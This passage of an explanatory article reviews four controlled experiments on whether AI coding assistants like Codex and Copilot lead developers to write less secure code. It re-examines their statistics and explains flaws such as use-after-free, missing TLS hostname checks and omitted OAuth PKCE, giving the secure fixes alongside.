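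On the database task, participants without security experience copied about 25% of the assistant's outputs, compared with about 7% for those who had it. On the directory task, both groups copied only about 5%, yet most answers were insecure. Participants must often have adapted the weak check or written a similar one themselves, so counting pasted snippets would underestimate the assistant's influence.

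Only 1% of requests to Codex mentioned security or safety, even though the instructions had called the problems security-related. One exception was Participant 1031, who put the comment "make this more secure" above a piece of C code.

Participants could also change the model's temperature, a setting that controls how much its output varies. At the default of 0, the model picks the most likely next piece of text each time. On the encryption task, 20% of those who changed the setting gave an insecure answer, compared with 70% of those who didn't. Perry and colleagues consider that a higher temperature may itself lead to safer code, but also that people who adjust settings may simply be better programmers. The experiment can't separate the two explanations because participants chose their own temperatures instead of being assigned them at random.

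### How strong the statistics are

In the abstract of the published paper, Perry and colleagues say that assisted participants wrote "significantly less secure code". Their abstract for a 2023 workshop omits "significantly". The more cautious wording fits the numbers better.

For the individual tasks, the text gives several p-values under 0.05. A p-value is the probability of seeing a gap at least this large if the assistant made no difference. These values match a standard test for comparing two shares, in which *a* and *b* are the shares in the two groups, *m* is the share in both groups together, and 33 and 14 are the group sizes:

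*z* = (*a* − *b*) / √(*m*(1 − *m*)(1/33 + 1/14))

A *z* beyond about 1.96 in either direction corresponds to a p-value below 0.05.

The database result depends on which of the paper's two figures for the control group is correct. According to the text, 36% of assisted participants and 7% of controls (one of 14) wrote a query open to injection, with p = 0.041. In the published table, the figure for controls is 21% (three of 14).

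The table is almost certainly right. Its 7 secure, 3 insecure and 4 ungradable answers add up to the 14 controls. The 7% in the text would mean only one insecure answer, leaving two people unaccounted for. That figure probably comes from the earlier draft, which also gives 7% and reports secure answers from 64% of controls. Those percentages would mean 9 secure, 1 insecure and 4 ungraded answers, which also total 14. The researchers seem to have later moved two control answers from secure to insecure and updated the table, but left the old 7% and its p-value in the text.

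Putting both versions into the formula shows how much depends on those two people:

- 12 of 33 against 1 of 14 gives *z* = 2.05 and p = 0.041, exactly as in the text.
- 12 of 33 against 3 of 14 gives *z* = 1.00 and p = 0.32.

The assisted group still did worse in the corrected figures, but a gap this large would occur by chance in about a third of experiments even if the assistant had no effect.

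The signing result is almost as fragile. One secure answer in 33, against three in 14 for the controls, gives p = 0.039. If one of those three controls had chosen a different library, the p-value would have been 0.15. This formula is also only approximate for such small counts, whereas Fisher's exact test works at any sample size and gives about 0.07 for signing. For plainly insecure encryption, where the text has p = 0.017, Fisher's test gives about 0.02, so that result is much less fragile.

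Testing several tasks also raises the chance of a false positive. If an assistant had no effect, five independent tests at the 0.05 level would still produce at least one "significant" result 23% of the time, since 1 − 0.95⁵ = 0.23. Perry and colleagues guard against this with the Benjamini-Hochberg correction, which sets stricter thresholds when there are many tests. They apply it to a regression for each task that estimates the assistant's effect while adjusting for security classes, student status and years of programming.

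None of the assistant's effects on the five tasks is statistically significant at the 0.01 threshold. Encryption comes closest, with p = 0.018. The p-values for the other four tasks range from 0.17 to 0.56, and the estimate for the C task favours the assistant.

In a regression on all five tasks together, the assistant multiplied the odds of a secure answer by an estimated 0.53 (p = 0.056). If half of the controls' answers were secure, for example, about 35% of the assisted group's would be. The standard error implies a 95% confidence interval from 0.28 to 1.02, which ranges from a severe reduction in the odds to no effect.

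Each participant contributed up to five answers, and someone careless on one task may well be careless on the next. The published regression table lists no term for the individual participant, so if the model treated the answers as independent, the true interval around this estimate is wider.

The regressions also required the researchers to class each answer as either secure or insecure. They counted partly secure answers as secure for the encryption and directory tasks but as insecure for the signing task, reasoning that the mistakes differ in severity. That choice is reasonable, but if they had counted partly secure signing code as secure, every signing answer they could grade would have been secure in both groups.

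A p-value of 0.056 is weak evidence of harm and doesn't show that there was none. With 14 people in the control group, the experiment could reliably detect only very large effects. The encryption result makes it likely that Codex led some people to use worse cryptography than they would have found on their own. The size of the effect on other kinds of code is uncertain.

### From students in 2022 to developers now

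Most participants were students working under a time limit on code that nobody would use. Perry and colleagues acknowledge that professional developers may know more about security and have more reason to test their work. The two experienced participants whose cryptography was flawed show that experience alone doesn't prevent such mistakes, but they are only two cases.

The larger limitation is the age of the model. Someone who asks a current assistant to encrypt a text is much less likely to receive a repeating XOR, and no longer has to struggle to get code in C. But people might also trust a better assistant more, so the experiment can't show whether they would now submit fewer flaws or just different ones. Later experiments with newer tools have had mixed results. *The Impact of AI-Assisted Development on Software Security* (2026) found no significant difference in security between developers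 who used Google's Gemini and those without an assistant, while *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage* (2026) found that GitHub Copilot helped professionals write working code but gave them only limited help with security.

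## Two experiments that found little or no harm

Two other experiments with early assistants found no clear loss of security. Sandoval and colleagues at New York University ran the first in 2022. Asare, Asokan and Nagappan ran the second at the University of Waterloo in Canada and described it in *A User-centered Security Evaluation of Copilot* (2024). Participants in both wrote parts of a larger program in C, whereas the Stanford participants solved short, separate tasks.

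### A shopping list in C

Sandoval and colleagues recruited students from two software courses and a student chat group, and offered them $50 each. The students had to write a program that manages a shopping list stored as a linked list, a chain in which each item holds the memory address of the next. They had two weeks to write 11 functions, including ones to add an item, swap two items and save the list to a file. They could search the web but not ask other people for code.

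The researchers randomly assigned the students to a control group or an assisted group. Both groups used the same browser-based editor, which gave the assisted group completions from code-cushman-001, a model the researchers chose for its speed. The model received at most 1,800 tokens of text before the cursor and nothing from other files, so it lacked the definition of a list item, which was in a separate file. Two students pasted the definition into their own file as a comment, which gave the model the right names to use. Current coding agents can read a whole project, so this experiment is evidence about an early kind of assistant.

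Fifty-eight students submitted code, 29 in each group. Of those who said whether they had written a linked list in C before, more than half had not.

### How the researchers counted flaws

Automatic tools were poorly suited to the study. CodeQL missed too many flaws and raised too many false alarms. The researchers also considered fuzzing, running a program on large amounts of random input to make it crash. Fuzzing rarely gives false alarms, but a crash stops the program before it reaches any later flaw, and it is hard to tell which crashes have the same cause.

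Three of the researchers read every program together, one function at a time, without knowing which group it came from. They used compiler messages and test results as a guide. They matched each flaw to a CWE type and counted it as severe if that type, or one it leads to, was on MITRE's list of the 25 most dangerous. Because they settled each case as a group, they could not measure how often separate readers would have disagreed.

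They then calculated a rate for each student:

rate = flaws in the student's valid functions / lines in those functions

A student with two flaws in a 30-line function and three in a 20-line function would have a rate of 5/50, or 0.1 flaws per line. The researchers averaged these rates within each group, once for all functions that compiled and once for those that also passed the basic tests.

The assisted group had the lower average in both cases, for all flaws and for severe ones. The largest gap was 22%, for severe flaws in functions that passed the tests.

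### What the 10% margin shows

Sandoval and colleagues used a non-inferiority test because a non-significant difference would have only weakly supported a claim of no harm. Medical researchers use such tests to check that a new treatment is not much worse than the existing one.

The test starts by assuming that the assistant does real harm, defined here as raising the rate of severe flaws by more than 10%. If the control group writes 100 severe flaws per thousand lines, this means the assisted group writes more than 110. The researchers then check whether the data are strong enough to reject that assumption. The p-value is the probability of a result at least this favourable to the assistant if the true increase were exactly 10%.

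For severe flaws, p was 0.04 among functions that compiled and 0.06 among those that also passed the tests. The paper describes both comparisons as significant, but only the first is below the usual threshold of 0.05. The second result matters more because it concerns code that works.

Neither result would meet the stricter standard used in medical trials. According to *The REthinking Clinical Trials Program Retreat 2023*, a non-inferiority study needs a one-sided 97.5% confidence interval, which corresponds to a significance threshold of 0.025.

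The margin is also a matter of judgement. *Equivalence and noninferiority trials* advises researchers to specify and justify it in advance. Sandoval and colleagues took their 10% margin from medical practice and acknowledge that software security has no agreed figure. An assistant that added 5% more severe flaws could pass their test, so passing doesn't show that the two groups' code was equally secure. It also doesn't show that either group's code was safe.

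### Flaws per function and in total

A rate per line can fall because functions get longer, even if they contain just as many flaws. Sandoval and colleagues also published the average number of severe flaws in each function that compiled, which avoids this problem. They included five programs that code-cushman-001 had written without a student:

| Function | Control | Assisted | Model alone |
|---|---|---|---|
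| Add an item | 3.05 | 3.38 | 2.60 |
| Update an item | 2.71 | 3.67 | 3.20 |
| Remove duplicates | 1.67 | 0.93 | 0.80 |
| Find the most expensive item | 1.00 | 0.63 | 2.80 |
| Sum of the averages for all 11 functions | 20.1 | 20.4 | 19.8 |

The last row gives the estimated number of severe flaws in a complete program, which is about 20 in every column. The figure for the model alone makes its code look slightly safer than it is, because its functions for saving and loading the list contained no severe flaws but also passed no tests.

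Many of these "severe" flaws are less serious than the label implies. The most common was a missing check for a null pointer, an address that points to nothing. Using a null pointer typically just crashes the program.

The assisted students did produce more severe flaws in total, because they produced more code that compiled. The published rows add up to 443 severe flaws in 226 functions for the assisted group and 306 in 169 for the control group. The paper's own totals don't match these sums, but they also show far more flaws in the assisted group.

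### Whose code contained the flaws

To find out where the assisted group's flaws came from, Sandoval and colleagues compared each final program with the suggestions the student had accepted. They looked first for exact matches, then for approximate ones in which up to half of the text could differ.

Of the 564 flaws, 63% were in code that students wrote themselves and 36% were in suggestions they accepted (16% in suggestions they left unchanged and 20% in suggestions they edited). Students wrote 60% of the lines themselves and accepted another 34% from the model, so each source's share of the flaws was roughly proportional to its share of the code.

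Removing the assistant would not have cut the number of flaws by 36%, because the students would have had to write those lines themselves, and their own lines were about as flawed.

### From a suggestion to the finished program

The editor saved a copy of each student's file every minute and recorded which suggestions the student accepted. The researchers could therefore follow one memory-safety flaw from the model's suggestion to the submitted program. It occurs when the program stores the name of a new item:

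```
new_item->item_name = item_name;
```

The line seems to copy the name, but it copies only the address where the name is stored. Suppose another part of the program reads "milk" into temporary memory, adds it to the list and then releases the memory. The list still holds the old address. When the program later prints the list, it reads whatever now occupies that memory, which might be nonsense or text that an attacker put there. This is called a use-after-free flaw, and in other programs it can let an attacker take control. The safe version gives the list its own copy:

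```
new_item->item_name = strdup(item_name);
```

A test that adds "milk" and prints the list will pass with either line, provided the original text is still in memory.

The published records cover 24 assisted students who submitted programs with this flaw. For 17 of them, the flaw first appeared in a suggestion from the model. The model suggested the flawed code to student 0640 five times. The student accepted it three times and submitted a program with the flaw in three places. Student c23b accepted it ten times and submitted a program with the flaw in five places.

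In the other seven cases, the student wrote the flaw first, and the model later suggested it to five of these students. This fits Pearce and colleagues' earlier finding that Copilot tended to reproduce flaws already present in a file. Use-after-free flaws were also somewhat more common with the assistant. The function for adding an item had an average of 1.15 such flaws in the assisted group and 0.95 in the control group.

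The model suggested the flaw to these 24 students 230 times, and they accepted it 53 times. Typing past a suggestion counted as rejecting it, so the 177 rejections don't show that the students recognised the problem. One student accounted for 69 of the suggestions and five of the acceptances. The records also leave out students who saw the flaw and avoided or removed it, so the records can't be used to work out how often a flawed suggestion stays in the code.

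The 63% and 36% figures depend on whether the student or the model supplied the flawed code, but the idea may have come from the other. Student dc47 first saw the flaw in a suggestion, rejected it, and then submitted a program with two instances of it. Those two instances would count as human-written, even if the suggestion had given the student the idea. Student a80d wrote the flaw first and later accepted three suggestions that repeated it, and those three could count as the model's.

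### Drop-out and the use of students

Of the 105 students who signed up, 47 (45%) never submitted code that the researchers could analyse. As with the subgroups in the Stanford experiment, random assignment can't guarantee that the students who finished were comparable across groups. Sandoval and colleagues don't break down the drop-outs by group. The final groups were equal in size, which suggests that each lost a similar number, but different kinds of people may have left each group.

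Dropouts could bias the comparison in either direction. If struggling students gave up in the control group but finished with the assistant, the assisted group would contain more weak programmers and the assistant would look worse than it was. If the control group lost able students who found the exercise tedious, the assistant would look better than it was. *The REthinking Clinical Trials Program Retreat 2023* notes that medical researchers increasingly prefer to analyse everyone they assigned to a treatment, but that doesn't help here because a student who submits nothing has no code to check for flaws.

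A similar selection occurred within the programs, because the flaw rates covered only functions that compiled. About 71% of the assisted group's functions compiled, compared with 53% of the control group's. Some of the assisted functions that compiled probably came from students who could not have got them to compile without the assistant.

The use of students may have hidden some harm. Sandoval and colleagues found 0.15 flaws per line, about twice the 0.07 that they quote as a figure for software in general. An assistant that makes as many mistakes as a novice won't make a novice's code much worse, but it could do more damage to the code of someone better. Suppose a professional writes 0.07 flaws per line and takes a third of the code from an assistant whose suggestions contain 0.15. If the professional repairs none of them, the combined rate is

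(2/3 × 0.07) + (1/3 × 0.15) ≈ 0.097,

which is nearly 40% higher than without the assistant.

In practice the increase might be smaller, since a professional would probably fix some of the flaws and cleaner surrounding code might lead to better suggestions. Professional code is not always much safer, either. Most participants in *The Impact of AI-Assisted Development on Software Security* were freelance or company developers, and those who worked without AI passed an average of only 1.81 of five security checks.

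### Copilot on an easier and a harder problem

Asare and colleagues tested the commercial version of GitHub Copilot with 25 people (23 students and two professionals). Each participant had an hour for each of two problems and used Copilot for only one. The researchers varied the order and told everyone to write secure code. The easier problem was to write a function that signs a user in to an application. The harder one was to write a function that carries out the transactions listed in a file and then renames the file.

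One of the researchers and a doctoral student independently checked each solution for a fixed list of CWE types, 11 for the sign-in problem and 12 for the transactions. Their agreement was 0.96 on a scale where 1 is perfect. The security score is the percentage of types that they did not find:

score = 100 × (1 − types found / types possible)

If a solution to the harder problem contained six of the 12 types of flaw, it would score 50. The score doesn't depend on how often a type occurs or how serious it is, so a memory leak counts as much as SQL injection.

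On the easier problem, the median score was 81.82 both with and without Copilot, which corresponds to having two of 11 flaw types. On the harder problem, the median was 54.17 with Copilot and 41.67 without. The finding that Copilot users wrote more secure code when the problem was difficult is based on this difference.

Asare and colleagues analysed only solutions that worked, which left 20 for the easier problem and 18 for the harder one. Their published scores and averages are enough to work out how many flaw types each of those 18 solutions contained:

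| Harder problem | Flaw types in each working solution |
|---|---|
| With Copilot (10 people) | 1, 3, 4, 4, 5, 6, 6, 7, 8, 8 |
| Without Copilot (8 people) | 1, 6, 6, 7, 7, 7, 7, 7 |

The medians are 5.5 and 7. If two of the people with seven types had each avoided one, the second median would have been 6 and the gap would have been 0.5 types instead of 1.5. The two worst solutions came from people who used Copilot.

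Neither difference was statistically significant (p = 0.36 for the harder problem and 0.44 for the easier one). A rough 95% confidence interval for the harder problem, calculated from the published averages, runs from three fewer flaw types with Copilot to 1.4 more. The experiment therefore can't establish that Copilot helped.

The experiment also can't establish that Copilot had no effect on the easier problem. The median number of flaw types per solution was the same with and without Copilot, but the mean was 2.5 with it and 2.1 without. *Evaluating rural health outcomes*, a paper on statistical methods, warns against treating a non-significant result as evidence that two groups are the same. It cites a review that found this mistake in 59 of 88 medical reports on equivalence.

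The design was meant to let each participant serve as their own control, but one problem was so much harder that the difference between a person's two scores mostly reflected which problem they had solved with Copilot. The researchers therefore analysed each problem separately, which meant comparing different people. Larger samples are hard to obtain because recruiting developers is persistently difficult in such research, as Egli and Balebako (2026) point out in *How to Compare the Security of Code Written by Humans to LLM-generated Code*.

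### Why an assistant might help more with hard problems

Asare and colleagues suggest that people who struggle with a problem stop looking for a secure solution and settle for any that works. Copilot's suggestions don't become less secure when the user struggles, so on this account Copilot would help people write more secure code for hard problems. By the same reasoning, someone who keeps security in mind throughout might write less secure code with Copilot than without it.

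The only direct support is that participants edited 17% of the suggestions they accepted on the harder problem and 22% on the easier one, which might mean they checked less carefully on the harder one. But these editing rates varied a lot between people, and the researchers did not measure how much attention anyone paid to security.

Two types of flaw account for the whole difference between the averages on the harder problem. Path traversal was possible in 4 of the 10 solutions with Copilot and 7 of the 8 without it, and injection of operating system commands in 5 of the 10 and 7 of the 8. Copilot may simply have suggested a safer way to handle the file. It did not help with SQL injection, which affected 9 of the 10 solutions with Copilot and 7 of the 8 without. With so few people, the pattern could also be chance, and the researchers found no significant link between Copilot and particular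 types of flaw.

Asare and colleagues could not use the screen recordings to trace individual flaws to Copilot. All participants accepted at least six suggestions, but they edited them and mixed them with their own code, and often a flaw was recognisable only once the file was finished. Nineteen of the 25 participants were using Copilot for the first time, so the results may not hold for people who have learned which of its suggestions to distrust.

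## The 2026 experiment with professional developers and security libraries

Mousavi and colleagues tested professional developers, whereas most participants in the Stanford, New York and Waterloo experiments were students. Their paper, *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage*, appeared in July 2026 and concerns security libraries. These are ready-made code for jobs such as encrypting a connection or signing in a user, so developers don't have to invent their own protection. But a developer can call a library in a way that works and still leave out a step the protection depends on.

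### Participants and method

Mousavi and colleagues recruited 44 developers through Freelancer, a website for contract work. Each did two tasks in Java during a two-hour session, one with GitHub Copilot and one without. The researchers split them into four groups, one for each combination of task order and Copilot use, so 22 participants did each task with Copilot and 22 did it without. Copilot ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o, and participants could use it through a chat panel or from within the code.

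All participants first read a short Copilot tutorial, which partly avoids a problem with the Waterloo study, where most participants had never used the tool. The researchers also told participants that they would judge the code on security as well as function, and stated in the task descriptions that the work was security-sensitive. Screen recordings let them exclude anyone who used an AI tool during the unaided task.

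Two reviewers independently checked each program that worked, or needed only minor changes to work, against a fixed list of known misuses. They agreed almost perfectly (0.97). They read the code by hand because CryptoGuard, a detection tool they tried, missed the relevant connection flaws, and they knew of no tool for the sign-in flaws.

Each person worked under both conditions, but nobody did the same task twice, so the comparison on each task is between different people, as in the Waterloo study.

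### An encrypted connection

In the easier task, participants used the Java Secure Socket Extension (JSSE), a library that comes with Java, to write a method that opens an encrypted connection to a server. The connection uses TLS, the protocol that also protects web pages.

Encryption is little use if the program is talking to the wrong server. The server therefore presents a certificate, a file that links its name to a cryptographic key and carries the signature of an organisation the computer trusts. The program has to check that the signature is valid and that the name on the certificate is the one it meant to contact. This Java code makes only the first check:

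```
SSLSocket socket =
    (SSLSocket) factory.createSocket("bank.example", 443);
socket.startHandshake();
```

Suppose an attacker owns the website evil.example and has a genuine certificate for it. The attacker controls a café's wireless network and redirects the program's connection to their own machine, which presents the certificate for evil.example. The signature is valid, so the program accepts the certificate and sends the attacker whatever it meant to send the bank. Three more lines, placed before the handshake, prevent this:

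```
SSLParameters params = socket.getSSLParameters();
params.setEndpointIdentificationAlgorithm("HTTPS");
socket.setSSLParameters(params);
```

None of the 44 participants checked the name. All 44 programs worked, because in an ordinary test the program reaches the right server and the missing check makes no difference. Copilot users finished in 14 minutes on average and the others in 26.

Oracle's *Java Secure Socket Extension (JSSE) Reference Guide* warns that this kind of connection does not check the name automatically. It also describes another Java class, used for connecting to web addresses, that checks the name by default.

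Java's defaults seem to have mattered far more than Copilot. JSSE checks the certificate's signature unless the developer replaces that part of the library, and 41 of the 44 participants left it alone. The other three, two of them unaided, wrote code that accepts any certificate. All 44 programs were unsafe with respect to another check, which was off by default.

The first of those figures would probably be worse in ordinary work. The researchers had already configured each computer to trust the test server's certificate, so the default check succeeded. A developer whose test server has an untrusted certificate gets an error, and the quickest way to clear the error is to accept every certificate.

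### Signing in with Google

The harder task was to let a Java program access a user's Google data through OAuth, a system that grants access without revealing the user's password to the program. It works in four steps:

1. The program opens a browser page at Google and requests access to certain data.
2. The user signs in to Google and agrees.
3. Google sends the browser back to the program with a temporary code.
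4. The program sends this code to Google and receives an access token, which it presents whenever it wants the data.

An attacker can interfere at step 3. In one attack, the attacker signs in to their own Google account and keeps the code without using it. They then trick the victim's browser into delivering that code to the victim's program. The program connects to the attacker's account, and files the victim saves may end up there.

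The `state` parameter can prevent this. The program generates an unpredictable value at step 1, and Google returns it at step 3. If the value is missing or wrong, the program rejects the response.

In another attack, a malicious program on the victim's computer steals the temporary code and exchanges it for a token before the real program does. The defence is Proof Key for Code Exchange (PKCE). The real program picks a long random text *v* and computes

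*c* = SHA-256(*v*),

where SHA-256 is a function that is easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. It sends *c* at step 1 and *v* at step 4. Google applies SHA-256 to *v* and issues a token only if the result matches *c*. A thief who has the code but not *v* gets nothing.

A developer who has heard of PKCE can still implement it incorrectly. According to Google's *OAuth 2.0 for Desktop Apps*, if a program sends the code challenge *c* without naming a method, the method defaults to "plain", which makes *c* identical to the code verifier *v*. An attacker who can read the first request then has *v*.

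None of the sign-in programs that the reviewers examined used either `state` or PKCE. Their counts for both tasks were as follows:

| Task | Flaw | Unaided | With Copilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connection | Old or unspecified protocol version | 19 of 22 | 18 of 22 |
| | Accepts any certificate | 2 of 22 | 1 of 22 |
| | Doesn't check the server's name | 22 of 22 | 22 of 22 |
| Sign-in | No `state` parameter | All reviewed | All reviewed |
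| | No PKCE | All reviewed | All reviewed |
| | Doesn't authenticate Google | All reviewed | All reviewed |
| | Sends data unencrypted | 2 programs | None |

Participants also kept the application's own password, called the client secret, in the code or in an unencrypted file. The researchers had asked participants only to obtain access tokens, but some also stored the tokens, always without encryption.

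No program in either condition was fully secure. Copilot's small advantages in the table could easily be due to chance. For protocol versions, a rough 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 26 percentage points fewer flawed programs with Copilot to 17 points more.

### How strict "fully secure" was

A program counted as fully secure only if it avoided every misuse on the list, including the less serious ones.

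Mousavi and colleagues counted a connection as flawed if the developer did not specify a protocol version, because Java might then choose an old, insecure one. But OpenJDK, the project that develops Java's open-source version, describes a change that turned off the old protocols TLS 1.0 and 1.1 by default in updates to older versions of Java, and Oracle's *TLSv1.0 and TLSv1.1 Are Disabled by Default* dates it to April 2021. With an up-to-date copy of Java, leaving the version unspecified is much less risky than asking for an old one. The paper does not state which version of Java the participants used, or how many of the 37 flawed programs named an old protocol.

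The client secret is an even weaker reason to fail a program. The sign-in programs printed in the paper use Google's method for applications installed on a user's computer. Anyone who has such an application can extract a password from it. Google assumes in its current guide that desktop applications cannot keep secrets, and wrote in an older one, *Using OAuth 2.0 for Installed Applications*, that the client secret in this setting is "obviously not treated as a secret". On a web server, which users can't inspect, a leaked client secret would be a real problem.

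Failure to authenticate Google is harder to assess. All but two participants used encrypted connections, and Google's standard Java library checks the server's certificate when it opens one. The paper doesn't explain what further check would have satisfied the reviewers.

PKCE is a more serious omission. Google lists both PKCE and `state` as "recommended" parameters in its guide, but elsewhere on the same page tells developers of desktop applications to always use PKCE. Google's own Java library lacked PKCE support before version 1.31.0, a flaw that INCIBE's *CVE-2020-7692* (2020), an entry in the Spanish cybersecurity institute's database, rates 9.1 out of 10 for severity. The library now supports PKCE, but the developer has to switch it on.

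A more lenient reviewer who ignored unspecified protocol versions, client secrets and the authentication of Google would still fail every connection program, because none checked the server's name, and every sign-in program, because none used PKCE.

The all-or-nothing standard also can't measure partial improvement. If an assistant had cut the average program from five flaws to one, the score would still have been zero. The counts for individual flaws are more informative, and they show little difference between the two groups.

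### Google's sample code has the same flaws

The assisted sign-in program that Mousavi and colleagues print is almost identical to Google's *Java quickstart*, a page of sample code for new users. The sample reads the client secret from a local file, stores tokens in an ordinary folder and does not switch on PKCE. Google publishes the same code for connecting to Gmail. Google warns in the quickstart that the simplified approach suits a testing environment, but someone who copies only the code, or a model that reproduces it from memory, omits the warning.

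The unaided program in the paper has a similar structure, so both groups may well have drawn on Google's sample, directly or indirectly. Mousavi and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o's ability to recognize these flaws is limited because of insecure patterns in public code. Mousavi and other colleagues had earlier tested ChatGPT on Java security libraries and found misuses in 70% of the programs, including all of the OAuth ones.

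If both groups started from the same flawed example, taking Copilot away would not have made the sign-in programs safer, because developers would have found the example through a search engine instead.

### Twice as many working programs

Without Copilot, 10 of 22 participants (45%) produced a working sign-in program, and with it 20 of 22 (91%) did. The average completion time was 62 minutes without Copilot and 23 minutes with it.

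This result is much stronger than the security results from the Stanford experiment. Fisher's exact test gives a p-value of about 0.003. Mousavi and colleagues also adjusted for participants' backgrounds and got p = 0.007.

All of these working programs were insecure, so Copilot doubled the number that someone could have put into use with a hidden flaw, from 10 to 20. The share of insecure programs stayed at 100%, and it would have had to fall to 50% to keep the number at 10. For models tested alone, this effect was a hypothetical calculation, but here the researchers measured it in people working on a realistic task.

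Faster work could widen the gap. If the average times include everyone who attempted the task, assisted participants produced about five times as many working programs per hour (2 × 62/23 ≈ 5.4). But few developers write sign-in code full time, so the number of such programs wouldn't rise fivefold.

The experiment ended when participants submitted their code, so it can't show what the 12 unaided developers who failed would have done at work. Some might have got the same insecure program running the next day, in which case Copilot would only have introduced the flaw sooner. Others might have asked a colleague who knew about PKCE. A few might have chosen something worse, such as asking users to type their Google passwords into the program. The doubling is reliable for one session, but the long-run effect could be smaller.

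More working programs are also a benefit, and the reason that people use assistants at all.

### What the developers noticed

Only seven of the 44 participants mentioned security in their requests to Copilot, and five of those had copied the wording from the task description. One pasted a sentence asking for a "properly configured SSL/TLS socket to securely connect to the server". The code Copilot returned for these requests still had one or two of the three connection flaws.

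The other two raised security deliberately. Participant D6, who reported being very familiar with security, told Copilot to act as an architect and security expert. The first answer still had all three connection flaws. Its code accepted any certificate, and Copilot included a note advising the developer to replace that part before real use. D6 asked Copilot to double-check the code "from a security pov", and Copilot restored the normal certificate check.

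Participant C9 got the sign-in program working and then asked for a security review. Copilot recommended storing the credentials in encrypted files or a secure vault. C9 read the advice and finished the task without acting on it.

After each task, participants rated their agreement with the statement that they had solved it securely. The published percentages convert to these numbers of people:

| Task | Condition | Disagreed | Neutral | Agreed |
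|---|---|---|---|---|
| Connection | Unaided | 3 | 2 | 17 |
| | With Copilot | 1 | 7 | 14 |
| Sign-in | Unaided | 5 | 3 | 14 |
| | With Copilot | 2 | 3 | 17 |

Mousavi and colleagues took disagreement to mean that a developer recognised the code was insecure. By that measure, developers recognised the problem in 8 of 44 cases without Copilot and 3 of 44 with it. The difference was not statistically significant.

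The result points in a similar direction to the Stanford finding that participants with an AI assistant were more confident, but the full ratings are less clear. Across the two tasks, 31 of 44 participants in each condition agreed that their solution was secure. On the connection task, Copilot users agreed less often and gave more neutral ratings.

The sign-in ratings are also ambiguous. Participants rated the statement "I believe that I solved this task securely", but 12 of the 22 unaided participants had not fully solved the task. Some of the five who disagreed may have meant that their program didn't work, rather than that they had spotted a security flaw.

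The ratings do show that most of these professionals misjudged the security of their own code, with or without an assistant. Most thought it was safe, even though they knew the researchers would check.

### A follow-up request for a security review

D6's success prompted Mousavi and colleagues to try the same thing on other participants' code. They still had the Copilot chat histories of 38 participants. They added the request "Please review the code and improve it based on security best practices" to the end of each one and examined Copilot's changes and advice.

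On the connection task, Copilot handled two of the three flaws well. It corrected the protocol version in 13 of 14 programs and gave relevant advice about the 14th. It also corrected the one program that accepted any certificate.

Copilot added the missing name check in only 42% of cases. In 45% of the rest, it advised the developer to check the name but did not write the code. These percentages are consistent with 19 connection programs, where Copilot added the check to eight, gave advice on five and missed the problem in six. Since all 19 originally lacked the check, at most eight could have become free of all three flaws.

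That is still a large improvement over zero, and it came from one sentence that takes no security knowledge to write. Copilot could evidently produce safer connection code than it first offered, which fits the earlier evidence that models recognise some flaws in their own code when asked.

The sign-in programs improved much less. Copilot advised against keeping secrets in the code but could not undo a choice the developer had already made. For stored tokens, it suggested hidden files or stricter file permissions, neither of which would stop an attacker with full control of the computer. It did not add or recommend `state`, PKCE or authentication of Google.

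A developer who didn't already know about PKCE couldn't have known that the review was incomplete. The advice about secrets and tokens was mostly sensible, and someone who followed all of it might reasonably have concluded that the program was now safe.

The test also provides little evidence about what happens when developers make the request themselves. The researchers judged the corrections by reading them, whereas a developer has to put them into the program and keep it working. C9 received useful advice and left the code unchanged. Every program had flaws, so the test couldn't measure how often Copilot would make needless changes to safe code.

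### The age of the model

GPT-4o was the latest model available in Copilot when Mousavi and colleagues ran the experiment, but it was out of date by the time they published. GitHub (2025) made GPT-4.1 the default for Copilot's chat and agent modes in May 2025. That August, according to GitHub's *Deprecation of GPT-4o in Copilot Chat* (2025), it withdrew GPT-4o from chat but kept it for completions. GitHub's *GPT-4.1 deprecated* (2026) announced that GPT-4.1 was removed from all of Copilot on 1 June 2026 and suggested GPT-5.5 as a replacement.

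Professionals working without AI also wrote no fully secure programs, and that result doesn't depend on which model the experiment used. A newer assistant would only have to do better than they did to improve security.

A current model might well add the name check or PKCE without a reminder, but it might also reproduce Google's sample code more faithfully, including its flaws. This experiment doesn't show which is more likely, although Kadam's re-test of newer coding agents suggests that working but insecure code is still common.

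If a newer assistant helped all 22 participants get the sign-in program working and made half of those programs fully secure, 11 working programs would have flaws, compared with 10 from the developers who had no assistant.

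## Why developers miss the flaws, and where the experiments disagree

Four controlled experiments have compared people who wrote code with an AI assistant and people who wrote it without one:

| Experiment | Participants | Model | Language | Comparison | Effect on security | Effect on confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perry and colleagues (Stanford) | 47, mostly students | codex-davinci-002 | Python, JavaScript, C | 33 people with the assistant, 14 without | Less secure on four of five tasks; p = 0.056 overall | Higher with the assistant on all five tasks |
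| Sandoval and colleagues (New York) | 58 students | code-cushman-001 | C | 29 people with the assistant, 29 without | Severe flaws per line at most 10% higher; p = 0.04, or 0.06 for working code | None reported |
| Asare and colleagues (Waterloo) | 25, mostly students | GitHub Copilot | C | Everyone used Copilot on one of two problems | No significant difference | Higher with Copilot on the harder problem only |
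| Mousavi and colleagues (Adelaide) | 44 professionals | GitHub Copilot with GPT-4o | Java | Everyone used Copilot on one of two tasks | No significant difference; no program fully secure | No significant difference |

### Where the results differ

Summaries can make these results seem to disagree more than they do. In *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage*, Mousavi and colleagues list the Waterloo finding in a table as "Improved security only for complex tasks", but their discussion counts the same experiment among those that found no significant improvement. The statistics support the description in the discussion.

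All four experiments are consistent with AI assistants making code slightly less secure. If assistants increased the number of flaws by 5%, the New York test could have missed it, because it was designed to rule out only increases above 10%. The Waterloo and Adelaide experiments were too small to detect a 5% change, and the Stanford confidence interval includes a slight loss of security.

The Stanford encryption task shows the clearest sign of harm, perhaps because its security depends largely on one choice of cipher or library. A single bad suggestion can therefore make the answer insecure. The New York students had many small opportunities to mishandle memory, and both groups wrote about 20 severe flaws per complete program, so one bad suggestion made little difference.

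In the Adelaide experiment, the unaided developers did so badly that Copilot could hardly have made things worse. None of them checked the server's name, so Copilot couldn't have raised the rate of that flaw. The experiment could have shown harm only for flaws that unaided developers often avoided, such as accepting any certificate.

The programming language may matter too. The New York and Waterloo participants wrote only C, and the only Stanford task where the estimate favoured the assistant was also in C. But the assistant probably had less influence on that task than on the others. Codex often returned code in the wrong language, and Perry and colleagues found that participants never copied its output directly into their C answers. The New York students, by contrast, accepted about a third of their lines from the model.

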